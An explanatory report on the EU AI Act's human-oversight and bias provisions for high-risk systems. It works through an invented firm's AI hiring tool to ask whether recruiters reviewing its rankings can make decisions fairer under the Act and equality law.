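# Human oversight in the EU AI Act and whether it makes decisions fairer

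## The AI Act, high-risk systems and the meaning of fairness

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans a short list of AI practices, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, adds transparency rules for some others, such as deepfake generators, and leaves most of the rest alone. High-risk systems must allow human oversight, which means a person must be able to follow the system's operation, disregard its output and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Those rights include non-discrimination, so EU lawmakers are relying on people to catch at least some of the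 unfair treatment that AI systems produce. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how often people catch it.

A hypothetical firm receives 200 applications for its trainee scheme, 100 from men and 100 from women. An AI tool that the firm bought from a software company scores and ranks all the applicants. A recruiter then reads the ranking, opens some of the applications and draws up the interview list.

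### A product-safety law that also protects rights

The Act works much like the EU's rules on toys or medical devices. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), Equinet's guide for the public bodies that promote equal treatment, places it within the EU's overhaul of product-safety regulation. Under such laws, the maker checks a product against a set of requirements before sale, documents the result and attaches the CE marking to declare that the product conforms. National authorities then monitor the market. The maker of a hiring tool carries out the check itself. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, which include hiring, only biometric systems currently require an outside assessor, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

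The Act adds the protection of rights to this. Under Article 1, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), an analysis of the Act's non-discrimination provisions, describes the Act as a mix of product safety and fundamental-rights protection. The Commission's first draft contained almost nothing on individuals' rights, and the Council of the EU added fundamental rights to the article on risk management only in 2022.

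The two parts fit together imperfectly. A toy maker can test before sale whether its paint exceeds the limit for lead. Fundamental rights, as Meding points out, are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and courts weigh them against one another case by case. It is therefore much less clear how the maker of an AI system could test in advance for a breach of equality law by a customer it has never met.

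The Act divides responsibility between the software company, which is the provider, and the firm, which is the deployer. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in professional activity. If the firm had built the tool for its own use, it would be both. The recruiter is neither, and the Act places no duties on the recruiter as an individual employee. Article 14 refers only to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", whom this report calls "overseers".

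Under this division, the software company knows how the model works but may never see the firm's applicants, and the firm knows rather little about the model. Meding concludes that fairness tests run by the provider alone may be too narrow, or wrong for the setting where the tool is used.

### How a system becomes high-risk

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts by checking whether the software is an AI system and what purpose the provider intends for it. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Much ordinary software falls outside that definition.

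The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes to high-risk status. One covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

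The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses including credit scoring, exam marking and hiring. Point 4(a), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers recruitment and selection systems, in particular those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

A system on the Annex III list can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

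- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

No exception applies if the system profiles people, which roughly means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

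The European Commission's *Employment* page applies these rules to hiring. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, and so is a tool that audits a firm's past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised records. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk. The Commission's example closely resembles the invented firm's tool. It compares applications with job descriptions or past hiring data, and recruiters can review and override its recommendations. It is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could push women or disabled candidates down the list. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that employers should not expect a "human in the loop" to change the classification. The human's role matters only as evidence that the tool itself performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that is already finished.

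These examples come from the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for public comment until 23 July 2026 and will not bind courts even once final. In another example, on background checks of applicants, the Commission accepts that human review can be "formally part of the process" while the system's output still heavily influences who advances. That is an assumption about how recruiters behave, and it needs evidence.

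### When the duties begin

The oversight duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, such as hiring. A week before that date, the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said they did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard has been published, on quality management for providers, and that the rest are still in development.

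Older systems get a further concession. If a private firm's tool was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The concession covers the type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. On this reading, a ranking tool first sold in November 2027 and never redesigned could stay outside the oversight duties indefinitely, even for firms that buy it years later. Vendors update software constantly, so a lot will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

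These duties therefore have no enforcement record, so any claim about their effect rests on the Act's text, draft guidance and studies of people reviewing algorithms in other settings. Equality law, by contrast, already binds the invented firm.

### How a ranking goes wrong

Suppose the software company trains the tool on the firm's records from the past ten years. Each record contains an application labelled "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the model until its scores predict these labels as well as possible, and the finished tool ranks new applicants by how closely they resemble the people the firm hired.

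Now suppose the firm's managers tended to prefer men over equally able women. The labels would reflect that preference, and a model that predicts them accurately would reproduce it. Deleting the column for sex would not fully solve this, because career breaks, part-time work and membership of a women's sports club all correlate with sex. If these were also associated with rejection in the old records, the model will give lower scores to applicants who have them. The bias can then reinforce itself, because the people hired with the tool's help become the next round of training data.

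A skewed ranking can also come from accurate records. If women in this line of work had fewer chances to gain early experience, the data may correctly show that they have less of it. Meding cites a distinction from earlier legal scholarship between biased training data and "unequal ground truth". Correcting the managers' prejudice should make the tool better at finding able people, but correcting for unequal experience requires a judgement, which cleaner data cannot provide, about how far a trainee scheme should make up for inequality that arose elsewhere.

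The skew is also hard to see from outside. According to the Commission's overview of the Act, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

### Bias, discrimination and fairness

People often use these three words interchangeably, and much of the confusion about oversight starts there.

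Bias is a systematic skew in data, in a model or in human judgement. The term is technical or psychological, and the Act uses it without defining it. Meding therefore uses a 2021 Commission definition, which describes bias as systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes. This wording is awkward because it builds unfairness into the meaning of bias and leaves out the managers, whose skewed judgement started the problem. The wording in the recitals of the 2026 amendment is more careful. It treats discrimination as one of the harms that bias can cause and recognises that deployers can also introduce bias.

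Discrimination is a legal finding, and EU law forbids it on the basis of protected characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic, whether or not the discrimination is intended. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. If the tool took points off because a person was a woman, that would be direct discrimination. If it took points off for career breaks, and women had more of them, that would probably be indirect discrimination unless the firm could justify the practice by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

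Bias and discrimination do not always occur together. A tool that misreads two-column CVs and gives those applicants lower scores is biased, but this does not breach equality law if the layout is unrelated to any protected characteristic. A requirement to work late shifts, however, can be indirectly discriminatory even when the tool applies it without error.

Fairness is the most loosely defined of the three. Meding notes that it is not a specific legal term, and the Act's articles do not define it. The nearest thing to a definition is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and have no binding force. The recital lists seven non-binding principles from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. One is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", which means developing and using AI in a way that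 includes diverse actors, promotes equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoids discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that the law prohibits. This is nearly circular as a test of fairness, because discrimination law still has to determine which impacts and biases are prohibited. "Human agency and oversight" is another of the seven principles, but the recital does not explain how either principle would support the other.

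Computer scientists have tried to define fairness more exactly. Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the selection rate or error rate, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment.

Even within group fairness, measures can conflict, as the trainee scheme shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are qualified, and the tool shortlists 30 of the qualified men and 18 of the qualified women. The selection-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share who receive a favourable decision, is 12 percentage points (30% against 18%). Yet qualified men and qualified women had the same 60% chance of being shortlisted. If the recruiter closes the gap by taking 24 qualified people from each group, the chance becomes 48% for a qualified man and 80% for a qualified woman. As long as only qualified people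 are shortlisted, no list can give men and women equal selection rates and also give qualified men and women equal chances. Meding reports that several common fairness measures are incompatible in this way, and warns that users can pick whichever measure makes their system look best.

The arithmetic also depends on somebody knowing who is qualified. If the count of 30 women comes from the managers whose preferences skewed the records, it may be too low, and the shortlist that looked even-handed would pass over qualified women.

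### The person over the tool

The recruiter brings another kind of bias into the process, called automation bias, which is the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 names this tendency and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, call it an "extra-juridical concept", meaning an idea from outside the law, which statutes rarely name. A recruiter who accepts every ranking passes on whatever skew the tool has. If the recruiter often departs from the ranking, this may remove some of that skew or may add the recruiter's own prejudices.

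Even a recruiter who spots the problem faces a legal difficulty. To correct for the tool's treatment of women, the recruiter may have to consider which applicants are women, and equality law restricts decisions made on that basis. Can a person overseeing such a tool make its results fairer, and can the law require that without contradicting itself?

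## What the Act requires of human oversight

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of an AI system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that equips people to oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose, train and support those people. A recruiter who oversees hiring software has no duties under the Act.

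### What the provider must build

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, with the help of suitable human-machine interface tools. For a hiring tool, these are mostly the screens on which the recruiter reads and changes the ranking. The Act does not define "effectively". The provider must meet this duty before selling the system, so a software company whose tool shows only a list of names would probably not comply just by telling its customers to be careful.

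Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, the software company's instructions might describe the ranking as a starting point for review, but a busy recruiter might invite the top 48 applicants without opening a single application. This behaviour is easy to foresee. If it counts as misuse, the software company has to plan for over-reliance as a risk of its product, which is more work than warning people about it.

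The same paragraph gives oversight particular importance where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The recruiter's oversight is therefore partly meant to deal with problems that remain after the provider has tested the model. This order is awkward for bias, because the errors that remain are likely to be subtle and the recruiter knows less about the model than the people who tested it.

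Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, for example a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted a first opinion. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a colleague reread a sample of rejected applications. The provider may use either kind or both, and the Article states no preference. This appears to allow a software company to leave most of the effort to its customers, though the company must still work out before the sale what they should do.

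Article 14(4) is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it, including for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for instance with the interpretation tools available;
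- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A buyer can check points (d) and (e) in a demonstration by seeing whether the software lets the recruiter move an applicant from 140th place onto the interview list. Points (a) and (c) depend on good information and a person able to use it. A recruiter who reads one application at a time may understand that the tool ranks applicants higher if they resemble past hires, but still have no way to see that women rank lower than equally able men.

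Point (b) requires the provider only to *enable* the recruiter to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the tool. The provider does not have to ensure that the recruiter is aware of it or relies on the tool any less. A training slide and a reminder above the ranking might be enough. A recruiter could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve every ranking without the provider having breached point (b), though a court might still ask whether such oversight was "effective" under Article 14(1).

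This wording is defensible, because a duty to guarantee the recruiter's independence of mind would make the software company answer for the firm's workloads and office habits, which it cannot control. But the Act does not give this task to anyone else, since Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that over-reliance also stems from a tool's design and the context in which people use it, which a duty to enable awareness does little to change.

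### Two people for remote biometric identification

For one type of system, remote biometric identification, the Act specifies how many people must check an output. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans (assuming that other laws allowed the cameras at all), two members of staff would have to check the match before anyone turned the visitor away. Article 12 requires the system's logs to record who checked the match.

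The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act gives no test for deciding when it is. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police use live identification in public places, a separate rule in Article 5 still forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that rests solely on the system's output, but involving one person is enough to satisfy that rule.

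The rule is based on the assumption that a second checker will catch mistakes the first one misses, which depends on how independently the two work. No similar rule applies to hiring, where a single recruiter may reject all 200 applicants.

### What the deployer must organise

The firm learns from the instructions for use what kind of oversight the software company has in mind. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including the technical features that help people interpret the output. They must also state the tool's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may put fundamental rights at risk. Separate performance figures for women and men would help the recruiter a great deal, but the software company has to include figures for specific groups only "when appropriate".

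Article 26 covers the firm's own duties. It must use the tool in line with the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the article also requires the firm to put the oversight measures into practice, make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The firm must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives this duty and the assignment of competent overseers as its examples of how deployers manage risk in practice.

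The firm remains free to organise its own staff and resources, and its choices affect how well oversight works. "Authority" is probably the easiest condition for firms to meet on paper. If the recruiter has to justify every departure from the ranking to a manager but never has to justify following it, the recruiter can override the ranking but has a reason not to. No provision expressly rules this out, though a regulator could argue that such a recruiter lacks the necessary authority. "Support" is just as open to interpretation, and could mean a technician to call, a colleague to consult or simply enough time.

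The firm's duty to monitor the tool goes beyond single applications. If it has reason to think that the tool, even when used correctly, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" to include an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory shortlist produced by the tool's skewed ranking would probably qualify, and the firm would then have to report it immediately. The Act therefore leaves its strongest response to bias to the firm, and the recruiter can trigger it only by persuading someone with the power to suspend the tool.

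In July 2026, lawmakers loosened a related duty, the AI literacy requirement in Article 4. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can do. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 4 already binds the invented firm, because the Act's general provisions have applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament. For overseers the change may matter less than it seems, since Article 26 will still require the necessary competence and training. But if the firm gives the formal oversight role to a manager, the recruiter who works through the ranking is covered only by the weaker duty in Article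 4.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, but not to ordinary private employers.

Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a compliance guide, gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Article 99 sets this ceiling for breaches by both providers and deployers. Large companies face whichever figure is higher, and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small employer with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The 2024 text does not list Article 4 among the provisions whose breach carries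 this fine. An authority would also have to prove the breach, which is much easier for a missing stop button than for a failure to enable awareness.

### Official guidance so far

The European Commission's guidance has so far covered only which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain that a ranking tool remains high-risk even when a person reviews its output, because classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human review does not change that purpose. The law requires oversight once a system is high-risk, and a provider cannot use it to avoid that classification.

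Under the draft, a software company also could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its tool into several modules, or into several AI agents that pass work to one another. The Commission would assess the parts together if they jointly served a high-risk purpose.

Final guidelines do not appear to exist yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the European Commission presented the draft more than three months late and that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. According to the general part of the Commission's draft, separate guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. An explanation of Article 14 would belong in those guidelines, but they do not appear to be out either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission did publish a draft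 template for the fundamental-rights assessment under Article 27 in November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

### The draft standard on oversight

More of the detail will probably come from a technical standard. A provider who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting several for the AI Act. One of them, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft), covers human oversight, which originally shared a draft with logging and transparency. According to the scope statement on the British standards body BSI's page for the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. It is therefore mainly for the software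 company and is unlikely to contain rules specific to hiring.

The German standards institute, DIN, sells the draft and publishes its table of contents for free as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table gives only the topics, not the requirements under them, so any account of what these headings mean for a hiring tool is partly inference.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

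- Retrospective review presumably means checking results afterwards, for example by comparing the last ten shortlists with the pools of applicants they came from.
- Alert-triggered intervention would have the system call for a person when something looks wrong, perhaps when no woman appears in the top 30.
- Continuous monitoring would have someone watch the system as it runs.

Before choosing among these, the provider would apparently have to identify risk scenarios and work out a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. In hiring, this might be several days, as long as the tool does not send rejections automatically. Other headings cover cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". The latter suggests that the drafters have considered overseers with too much to do.

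The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause could matter a lot, because Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test. The table of contents does not show who would take the test, how many errors they would have to catch or what would happen if they failed.

The draft also separates four functions that the Act names without defining: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. For the recruiter, disregarding the output could mean judging an application without the tool's score, and overriding it could mean replacing the tool's recommendation with the recruiter's own. Reversing would apply later, for instance when the recruiter withdraws a rejection already sent. A safe state is less obvious for a hiring tool than for a machine, but presumably the process would pause and nobody would receive an automatic rejection.

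Judging by its heading, a separate clause limits how much residual risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. This could narrow the freedom that Article 14(3) seems to give software companies. The clauses on remote biometric identification include "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", which may clarify what "separately" means in the two-person rule.

The public enquiry on the draft, in which anyone could comment, ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. No result appears to be public yet, and the draft does not yet give anyone a presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards, which lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, criticism of a weak test for automation bias, for example, would not change the first edition. The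 quality-management standard, the only one published so far, took about a year from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the oversight standard would appear in the summer of 2027, a few months before the duties begin for hiring tools.

### Spain's practical guide

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published more concrete advice. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) grew out of a pilot scheme with companies and goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that proposes social aid for families and one that proposes insulin doses. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the 2026 amendment.

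Its most distinctive idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer switches it on before launch or during training to see whether staff notice them. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The mode must work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

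The invented firm could use the same method by giving an excellent application a very low score and watching whether the recruiter overrides the score. This would test attention to a single striking mistake. But bias is usually a pattern, so a better exercise would lower the score of every applicant with a career break by a few points and see whether the recruiter notices. The guide sets no pass mark. People may also be more alert in a training session than on an ordinary day, so a good result would not prove much about routine work.

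AESIA also distinguishes "human in the loop", where a person approves each action before it takes effect, from "human on the loop", where the system acts and a person can reverse the result later. For high-risk systems it usually recommends prior approval, even when there are many cases, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. The draft European standard, however, lists retrospective review as a separate category. The two may be compatible if the standard limits retrospective review to reversible decisions, but a rejected applicant who has since taken another job will gain little from a later correction.

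Further measures in the guide are more ordinary, and probably just as useful:

- The interface should present information in language suited to each user. In the aid example, officials can see how accurate the predictions are and how consistently the system treats similar families.
- An applicant family can find out why it was refused and what would have changed the result.
- Managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors share responsibility for the system, and they pay special attention when a new version arrives.
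- Staff training ends with an evaluation of whether people absorbed it.
- The system records both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it explicitly requires the log to identify the human checkers only in the case of remote biometric identification. Unless a hiring tool stores both its rankings and the recruiter's decisions, the firm cannot tell how often the recruiter departs from the rankings, or whether those departures help or harm women.

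### The trainee scheme under these rules

The table below applies the five abilities in Article 14(4) to the trainee scheme. The Act does not prescribe anything this specific, so the entries are examples of what would plausibly comply.

| Ability | The software company supplies | The firm arranges | The recruiter can |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | A plain account of the tool's limits and known weak spots | Training on those limits, and time to look at whole shortlists | Notice that applicants with career breaks cluster near the bottom |
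| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the interface and training material | Practice rounds with planted errors | Recognise that a high score may colour the reading of an application |
| (c) Interpret the output | The main reasons for each score | A technician who can answer questions | Tell a missing qualification from a misread two-column CV |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | A control for changing a rank or hiding the score | Permission to depart from the ranking | Put the applicant in 140th place on the interview list |
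| (e) Intervene or stop | A stop function that also holds back automatic rejections | A fallback procedure for reading applications by hand | Halt the ranking in the middle of a recruitment round |

Every row depends on both companies, because even a well-designed override control does little good if the firm expects the interview list within the hour, and a patient, well-trained recruiter can do little with a tool that gives no reasons for its scores.

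In this example, a recruiter who reads applications one by one will not see the 12-point difference between the selection rates of men and women. A recruiter who opens only the 48 shortlisted applications will see that men outnumber women, but not how many of each applied. To find the difference, the recruiter needs a count by sex for the whole pool. Point (a) mentions "unexpected performance", which might cover such a figure, but Article 14 never expressly requires the tool to show results by group.

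### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. Reviewing the 200 applications would take the recruiter 16 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each, or an hour and 40 minutes at thirty seconds each. An authority that objected to the faster pace would have to rely on general wording, such as the "necessary support" in Article 26 or the requirement in Article 14(3) that oversight match the risks.

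The Act also does not specify when an overseer should step in. Article 14(4)(d) makes it possible for the recruiter to depart from the tool's output "in any particular situation", but it does not describe any situation in which the recruiter must. The firm has to suspend the tool if it has reason to think that using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. It is unclear whether the 12-point gap would be enough. In that example, qualified men and qualified women had the same chance of being shortlisted, so the firm could argue that the tool was working properly. An authority could reply that nobody should trust the firm's count of who was qualified. The draft standard's clauses on alerts and risk scenarios may lead providers to set their own thresholds, which would at least give the recruiter a basis for deciding when to step in.

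The largest omission is a standard for successful oversight. No provision states what share of wrong or biased outputs an overseer must catch, or requires the recruiter to make better decisions with the tool than the tool would make alone. Article 9 arguably supports a stricter reading. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics set in advance and to reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, so a software company that relies on human review to do this should have evidence that the review works. But the company chooses the metrics itself, and no court has ruled on the point.

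Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The firm can therefore look up the tool's accuracy, but no rule entitles it to a figure for how often recruiters notice the tool's errors.

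## What the Act and equality law require on bias

Besides human oversight, the Act requires providers to look for bias in their data before they sell a high-risk system. EU equality law forbids discriminatory decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. It applies a different test from the Act, so a firm can break equality law by using a hiring tool that meets the Act's requirements on bias.

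### What the provider must check

Article 10 governs the data used to train, tune and test high-risk systems. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine these data sets for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

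The software company would start with the firm's ten years of hiring records. It might compare how often the firm hired women and men, and check whether applicants with career breaks were rejected more often. Article 10(3) also requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Records in which half the applications came from women and every one was copied correctly could meet that standard and still reflect the managers' preference for men.

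Article 10(2)(d) may help more here, because it requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The label "hired" measures whom the managers chose, not who would have done the job well. A software company that took this duty seriously would have to write that difference down, and might train the tool on later job performance instead, though this would help only if managers rated performance fairly.

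The Act sets no limit on how much bias may remain. To detect bias, the provider may need to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which Article 4a allows under strict conditions.

When the provider reports performance for specific groups under Article 13(3)(b), its choice of measure can affect which group the tool seems to favour. One possible measure is accuracy, the share of applicants whom the tool sorts correctly into qualified and unqualified. In the trainee scheme, the tool misses 20 of the 50 qualified men and 12 of the 30 qualified women, and makes no other mistakes, so it is 80% accurate for men and 88% accurate for women. A recruiter who saw only those figures would think the tool works better for women, although it shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women.

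Meding doubts that Article 13 obliges providers to use any fairness measure from computer science. The rules on technical documentation go a little further by requiring providers to record the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". But this documentation is mainly for the authorities, and the firm using the system has no general right to read it.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, but only in systems that keep learning after they reach the market. If the tool updated itself after each hiring round, the rule would clearly apply. If the software company froze the model and released a retrained version every year, the same loop would run more slowly, and Article 15(4) might not cover it. Article 10(2)(f) probably would, because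 it specifically mentions data in which outputs influence future inputs.

### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how most of the AI systems listed in Annex III affect fundamental rights. Other deployers must do this only for AI that judges people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risks and sets prices in life and health insurance. Meding writes that the duty never falls on private parties, but Article 27 explicitly includes some.

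A city council that bought the same tool to hire trainees would have to describe how and how often it would use the tool, which groups the tool was likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also have to explain what it would do if that harm occurred, including how people could complain, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not expressly require the council to give up a tool that the assessment shows to be risky.

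Article 27 does not cover the invented firm, but the firm may still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If so, Article 26(9) of the Act requires it to use the information in the provider's instructions for that assessment. The assessment can cover discrimination, though it starts from the processing of personal data.

### The draft standard on bias

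Providers may eventually get more detailed rules from a technical standard, prEN 18283. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the standard is to define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the system itself, including bias from an algorithm's design. This makes it broader than Article 10, which is about data.

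The standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. This wording seems to let providers and deployers help decide what counts as bias. A software company that specified "predict whom this firm would hire" might argue that lower scores for women met its specification. But the scope also places the standard "in the context of the AI Act", which presumably rules out such a crude reading, since a specification cannot override Article 10.

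DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an English draft dated November 2026, two years after the project began, but gives no dates for a public enquiry. The bias standard therefore appears to be behind the oversight standard, whose enquiry closed in October. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, notes that a European technical specification on unwanted bias in machine learning already exists, but stresses that it is not a standard.

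The work may speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the exceptional measures for key AI standards include small drafting groups of experts who are already active. If the committee uses such groups for this standard, a few insiders could decide how much bias is acceptable, which courts and legislators have avoided putting a number on.

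### A technical property and a legal judgement

*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student thesis from the University of Vienna, argues that the Act regulates bias and leaves discrimination to equality law. Deman reasons that because the EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to build the internal market, it relied on the methods of product-safety law, which work best on properties that engineers can measure, such as skew in a data set. Discrimination, by contrast, is a legal judgement. Deman concludes that a system can comply fully with the Act and still produce discriminatory outcomes.

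Meding reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, searching the Act for every provision on discrimination, bias, fairness and fundamental rights. Article 10 covers the data used to develop a system, and Article 15(4) covers the system's outputs only in feedback loops. Meding finds no direct rule on discriminatory outputs from a tool that does not learn after sale, and so expects ordinary equality law to apply to those outputs.

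Besides the missing definition of bias, Meding mainly criticises the Act's rules for concentrating on training data and tending to overlook design choices. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider is also expected to know in advance which biases are likely to lead to discrimination, which is very hard to predict for large models. It is unclear how the Act treats intersectional discrimination, where the disadvantage affects, say, older women but neither women nor older people in general. A provider that checked sex and age separately would miss this disadvantage.

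Deman worries more about what happens once people use the system. No provision covers "emergent bias", which arises when several AI systems interact. For example, the firm might combine its ranking tool with another vendor's video-interview tool, both slightly skewed against the same applicants. The European Commission's plan to assess linked modules together may not help, because the firm itself would be combining two separate products.

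Deman also finds a gap in Article 9, on risk management. The provider must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the paragraph that requires countermeasures refers only to risks from intended use. On a literal reading, the software company would have to study what happens when recruiters approve rankings unread, but Article 9 would not require it to address the risks it found. Deman acknowledges that this may be a drafting mistake, and Article 14 separately requires oversight to address foreseeable misuse.

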